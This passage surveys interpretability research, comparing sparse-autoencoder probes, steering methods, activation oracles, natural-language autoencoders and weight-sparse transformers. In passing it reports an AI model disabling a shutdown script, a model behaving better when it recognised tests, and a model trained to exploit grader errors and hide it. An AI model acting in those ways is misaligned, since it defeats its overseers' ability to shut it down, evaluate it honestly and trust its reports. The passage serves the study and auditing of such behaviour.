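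The score was the probability that a probe would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing gets 0.5. An ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on new kinds. Probes that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 features fitted it and did well on similar prompts but distinctly worse on the new kinds, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat transcripts closed only about half the gap.

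Part of the problem was that the autoencoder's reconstruction lost information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the reconstruction instead of the original activity, its score fell by 0.048 on new kinds of prompt but by only 0.002 on familiar ones, so tests on familiar prompts alone would hardly have revealed the loss.

The linear probes had already benefited from the autoencoder, though, because it helped the team find flaws in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the autoencoder's best features for telling the two kinds of prompt apart responded to question marks, because only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed this clue and others like it before comparing the methods, and isn't sure it would have noticed them with linear probes alone.

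### Adding autoencoders to the toolkit

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader test with 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or basketball players. They asked whether adding autoencoder probes would help a researcher who already has five ordinary kinds of probe. For each task, this researcher tries every method, keeps the one that does best on a validation set, and then measures it on fresh test data. This guards against the common mistake of training many autoencoder probes and reporting the best test score, which will sometimes beat the ordinary probes by luck.

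With plenty of data, the imagined researcher chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on the test data fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, making one answer much rarer than the other, or flipping up to half the labels. Autoencoders gave no meaningful average improvement under any of these conditions. When the test data differed from the training data, for example in language, ordinary probes usually did better.

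Readable labels did help in a small follow-up. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". The eight features that best separated the examples included one for mentions of living rooms and one for objects and materials in scientific experiments. A language model ranked the features by how relevant their labels were, and the researchers dropped the lower-ranked ones. On two of the three tasks, keeping only the top feature raised the score on changed data, by 0.024 and 0.052. This method wouldn't work on a linear probe, because its numbers have no labels.

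In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers describe being repeatedly fooled by promising results that disappeared once they found a stronger baseline. They add that they "really wanted SAEs to win", but their taste for the readable tool did not determine what they published, because they tested it against baselines that could beat it.

### Steering

Wu and colleagues compared ways of making two Gemma models write about a chosen concept, using 500 concepts for each of four layers. Another language model gave every answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which a low rating reduces more than it would an ordinary average. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the score 0.

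The best way to get the model to include a concept was to ask it to. Fine-tuning, which means training the model further, came second. Difference in means was among the best methods for detecting a concept. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that this result was unfair to autoencoders. Asking is hard to beat because developers train these models to follow instructions. The feature labels were also poor because a language model had written them. They instead matched features to the tags, such as "baseball", that users put on posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. With these labels, steering came close to a lightweight form of fine-tuning but still fell short of asking.

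So at least some of the autoencoder's directions were better than their names suggested. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, after filtering out features that seemed unlikely to affect the output. Their result shows that some features steer well, but it doesn't show whether a researcher who wants to steer a particular concept will find a feature for it. Their method also loses one of the autoencoder's main attractions, that it needs no labelled data.

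### Finding what nobody was looking for

Autoencoders have done better when researchers don't know in advance what to look for. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a project on why models make things up. The researchers came across features that seemed to be active only for people and things the model knew facts about. Strengthening such features could make the model invent an answer it would otherwise decline to give, or say it didn't know something it did.

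Researchers have also used autoencoders to uncover a goal that colleagues had trained into a model and hidden. Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who worked on that experiment, later noted that searching the training data by meaning also worked well. Other researchers often found a simpler method that matched an autoencoder's successes, so autoencoders are useful for discovery but are not the only tool for it.

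Marks also disputes what the probing tests measured. He argues that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not produce better probes, because the tests rely on the assumption that a classifier generalises better if it depends on only a few sensible concepts. A commenter in the same discussion compares the problem to that of a general whose foreign troops have a slightly different idea of honour. Understanding their idea will help the general predict what they do, but it may be a poor guide to whether they act honourably by the general's standards. Similarly, a model's concept close to harmful intent may not match the labels in a test. A linear probe would fit the labels, so it might outperform an autoencoder that describes the model correctly.

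That is a good reason not to treat a probing score as a measure of truth. But it doesn't show that the autoencoders were useful for this task, and their reconstruction errors remain a problem either way.

Marks thinks readable features are most useful when no data can separate two concepts. For example, if every nurse in a collection of biographies is a woman and every professor is a man, a probe for profession could rely on gender, and no labelled example would expose the mistake. Someone who can read the features could switch off those for gender. But deleting gendered words from the text turned out to work well in the case Marks had studied. He concedes that the task was therefore easier than he had thought, but not that the general argument fails.

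### The pragmatic turn

By December 2025 Google DeepMind's team had given up full reverse-engineering as its main aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises researchers to pick a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI, find a "proxy task" on today's models that tracks progress towards it, and try the easiest methods first. The team had spent months improving the trade-off between an autoencoder's accuracy and its sparsity, without knowing what a slightly smaller error would make possible.

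The main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%, but it had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did no better.

In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The team found a fix by reading the model's written reasoning, without needing to look inside the network. The reasoning suggested that the model was confused about whether finishing its task or allowing the shutdown took priority. When the team said in the prompt that the shutdown came first, the model always complied.

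The team admits to a strong bias towards fancy and intellectually satisfying techniques, which it says often leads to poor decisions. It warns that being intellectually satisfying "isn't the same as being important" or true. This is some of the best testimony for the argument against taste, because it comes from people who share the taste and have looked back at how it harmed their work. But most of it is about their choice of methods and projects, and it gives less evidence about whether the elegant explanations they reached were false.

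The team thinks that networks have some legible structure, which accounts for the main influences on their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. It thinks interpretability has succeeded with the legible part and made little progress on the rest. One of the team's own neat findings was that a single direction in a model's activity controls whether it refuses a request. If that is right, deleting the direction should stop the model refusing, and it did.

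Judging research by tasks may lead researchers to abandon a tool that reveals how a model works because it loses to a simple baseline, and to keep a tool that wins for unknown reasons. The team acknowledges that researchers can also overfit to a task. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes that it should lie could score perfectly on a test and miss every strategic deception. In response to the worry about understanding, the team says that a proxy task can simply be a prediction, such as what will happen if someone alters a certain part of the network. That is a sound answer for tests of mechanisms like the refusal direction, but not for contests between probes. Such a contest measures only how well each probe sorts prompts, and every probe could fail to capture how the model sorts them.

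### Training a model to explain another

Someone who applied the bitter lesson to explanation would stop designing readable features and train a model to do the explaining. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to take another model's activity as input and answer questions about it in English. They trained the oracles on questions with known answers, on yes-or-no classification, and on predicting the text around the point where the activity was recorded. Adding more varied training data consistently improved the results. In one test, a model had learned to give hints about a secret word, "tree", without saying it. The oracle named the word from the model's activity.

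A correct answer from an activation oracle doesn't prove that it has read what the model has computed. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that the oracle may have reconstructed the surrounding text and worked out the answer from that. For example, if the text is "The capital of France is", an oracle that recovers those words can report that the model is representing Paris, even if the model is about to output "Lyon".

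Oracles also need examples with known answers, which are hard to get for a model's internal states. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train without them. Their system has the same basic plan as a sparse autoencoder, with a passage of English in the middle instead of a list of features:

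1. A verbaliser, which starts as a copy of the model under study, receives the activity from one point in a text and writes a description of it.
2. A reconstructor, a shortened copy of the same model, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activity.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a close reconstruction, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error.

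The score is the share of variation explained:

1 − (error of the reconstruction) / (error of always guessing the average activity)

If guessing the average gives a mean squared error of 1 and the reconstruction gives 0.3, the score is 0.7. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

That score doesn't require readable English. Before the main training, the researchers trained both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about as it read each text. In some early runs without this step, the descriptions became garbled while the score kept rising. The finished descriptions kept the layout of Claude's summaries. Their readability therefore came largely from the designers, and is weak evidence that the model's activity is naturally organised in readable terms.

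The descriptions have still been useful. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. Descriptions of the model's activity mentioned a foreign language long before the model used it, as if it had classified the user as a non-native English speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose answers had not.

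They also had AI agents audit a model that colleagues had trained to exploit errors in the system that graded its answers, and to hide that it did so. With the descriptions, agents could find the cause of its behavior without seeing any training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. But when agents could search the documents that had taught the model about these errors, plain search worked well and the descriptions added nothing.

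Training an explainer of this kind takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model, the main stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips, or 576 chip-hours. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every point in a transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens is impractical.

### Fluent and false

The descriptions often contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were more reliable than specific ones, and that true statements were more likely to recur in descriptions of neighbouring points. Readers can check statements about the text against the text itself, but they can't check a statement that the model secretly suspects a test in the same way.

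*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether the reconstruction score can distinguish true descriptions of a model's activity from false ones. It compared each true description with eight alternatives at a time. When the alternatives described other activity, the true description scored higher in all 320 comparisons. When they were fluent versions of the true description with one, two or four claims falsified, the true description scored higher only 56–64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A description scores well if it distinguishes one state of the model from others, which it can do while getting important details wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the same criticism in its title.

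More training doesn't clearly reduce false or unsupported claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased even as the explanations became better at predicting what the model would do. Lek and colleagues attribute this partly to scoring a single guess. Suppose one description fits a number that is −2 or 2, equally often, and another fits a number that is 0 three-quarters of the time and otherwise −4 or 4, equally often. The best single guess is 0 in both cases, with an average squared error of 4, so the usual score can't distinguish the two descriptions. Lek and colleagues propose training on the whole range of activity that fits a description.

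In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims with several changes to the method, and let the explainer use activity from several layers and positions. They also found that the explainer improved at all the auditing tasks early in training, but that extended training could make it worse at some of them. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has tried a different safeguard, making its explainer compress the activity into a few learned concepts before answering a question, so that the answer can draw only on those concepts.

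All this limits how far the bitter lesson applies to explanation. Chess programs trained on the result of the game, which was what everyone cared about. No one has a similar score for the truth of an explanation, and more computation improves only what the score measures. A sparse autoencoder, for example, can score well without finding the true features in its data. In tests on artificial data by Korznikov and colleagues, three of the four designs explained about 71% of the variation but missed nearly all of those features.

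A trained explainer also brings back the problem of judging explanations by how they read. It states its mistakes in the same confident English as its discoveries, and the people who found bad psychological explanations more satisfying when they included a sentence about the brain would have little protection against those mistakes. Good prose isn't a reliable sign of progress either, since descriptions from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' system became more informative but worse written as training went on.

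Interventions are a better test than prose or reconstruction. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, and a description of its activity suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activity, and steered the model with the difference. The couplet then ended on "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This is evidence that the description had captured part of the plan, but only part.

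### Networks trained to be readable

Other researchers have instead changed the network to make it easier to explain. An ordinary transformer connects nearly everything in one layer to nearly everything in the next. OpenAI's researchers trained transformers with most weights forced to be zero, so each part had few connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compares these with ordinary transformers that predicted text about equally well. On a set of simple tasks, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller. Removing only the small circuits badly damaged performance, so they were necessary for the tasks, as well as nearly sufficient.

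In July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* extended the approach from circuits to single weights. A substantial share of the nonzero weights had explanations that passed the paper's checks, far more than in ordinary models. Single weights are hard to explain partly because the same weight can contribute differently to many circuits, which sparse training is meant to reduce.

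These results support compact explanations, at least for networks designed to favour them. The designers supplied no concepts. They built in only a general preference for few connections and let training decide which to keep, so this is not the kind of domain knowledge that Sutton warned about.

Sparse training does face his other objection, that a designer's preferences can make extra computation harder to use. Graphics chips are built to multiply complete grids of numbers, so scattered zeros save them little work. A developer with a fixed budget can usually get a more capable model by not forcing weights to zero. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, there are no signs that such methods will become efficient enough for leading models. Hardware better suited to scattered zeros could change that, as graphics chips once made neural networks more practical.

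Researchers also can't be certain that what they learn from a readable model applies to an unreadable one, even if the two perform equally well. OpenAI's researchers have tried to link them by training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate activity between them. If a circuit in the sparse model corresponds to something in the ordinary one, altering the circuit and translating the change across the bridge should have the predicted effect on the ordinary model. Researchers could then use the sparse model to develop testable explanations of the ordinary one, and its inefficiency would matter less because nobody would need to deploy it.

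### The case for full reverse-engineering

Defenders of full reverse-engineering, who want a complete account of how a network computes its answers, can accept nearly all of these results. Potts, who helped create AxBench, is one of interpretability's strongest supporters. He points out that number theory seemed irrelevant until modern encryption, and that people once mocked neural networks as a dead end. He also cites discoveries inside networks that have already led to better designs. For example, induction heads are parts of a transformer that continue patterns from earlier in a text, and their discovery helped researchers improve a different kind of language model.

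Potts's list of late successes has the same weakness as Sutton's examples, because it leaves out the obscure fields that stayed obscure. A better argument is that nobody can tell beforehand which fields will stay obscure. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the uses of their theories before working them out. DeepMind's team accepts that the most important insights may come from undirected curiosity, but replies that the field already has too much of this work because researchers enjoy it, and that checking progress every few weeks would stop them from drifting.

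Marks doubts that completeness would add much. He argues that if detailed and exhaustive interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. He is probably right for many purposes. For example, a rough hint was enough to trace the Russian answers to their source. But researchers can't use a partial account to rule something out. If they understood 90% of a model's mechanisms, they might find a hidden goal among them, but they couldn't show that the other 10% didn't contain one. Most of the benefit for that purpose would come only when the account was nearly complete, so low scores on today's tasks would be weak evidence against the project.

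They would still be evidence about how far away it is. The obstacles DeepMind's team lists include two familiar problems, autoencoders' reconstruction errors and the backup parts that take over when someone switches off part of a model.

If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, Potts would rely for now on large teams of people and AIs trying to make it misbehave, and would invest in interpretability for the time when such tests stop working. In August 2025 he could not name a case in which interpretability had solved a safety problem. When GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed from its answers, and OpenAI fixed the problem by changing the training and the instructions. The example of the Russian answers comes closer to such a case, but a trained explainer provided the clue, the training data confirmed it, and nobody had to work out the mechanism.
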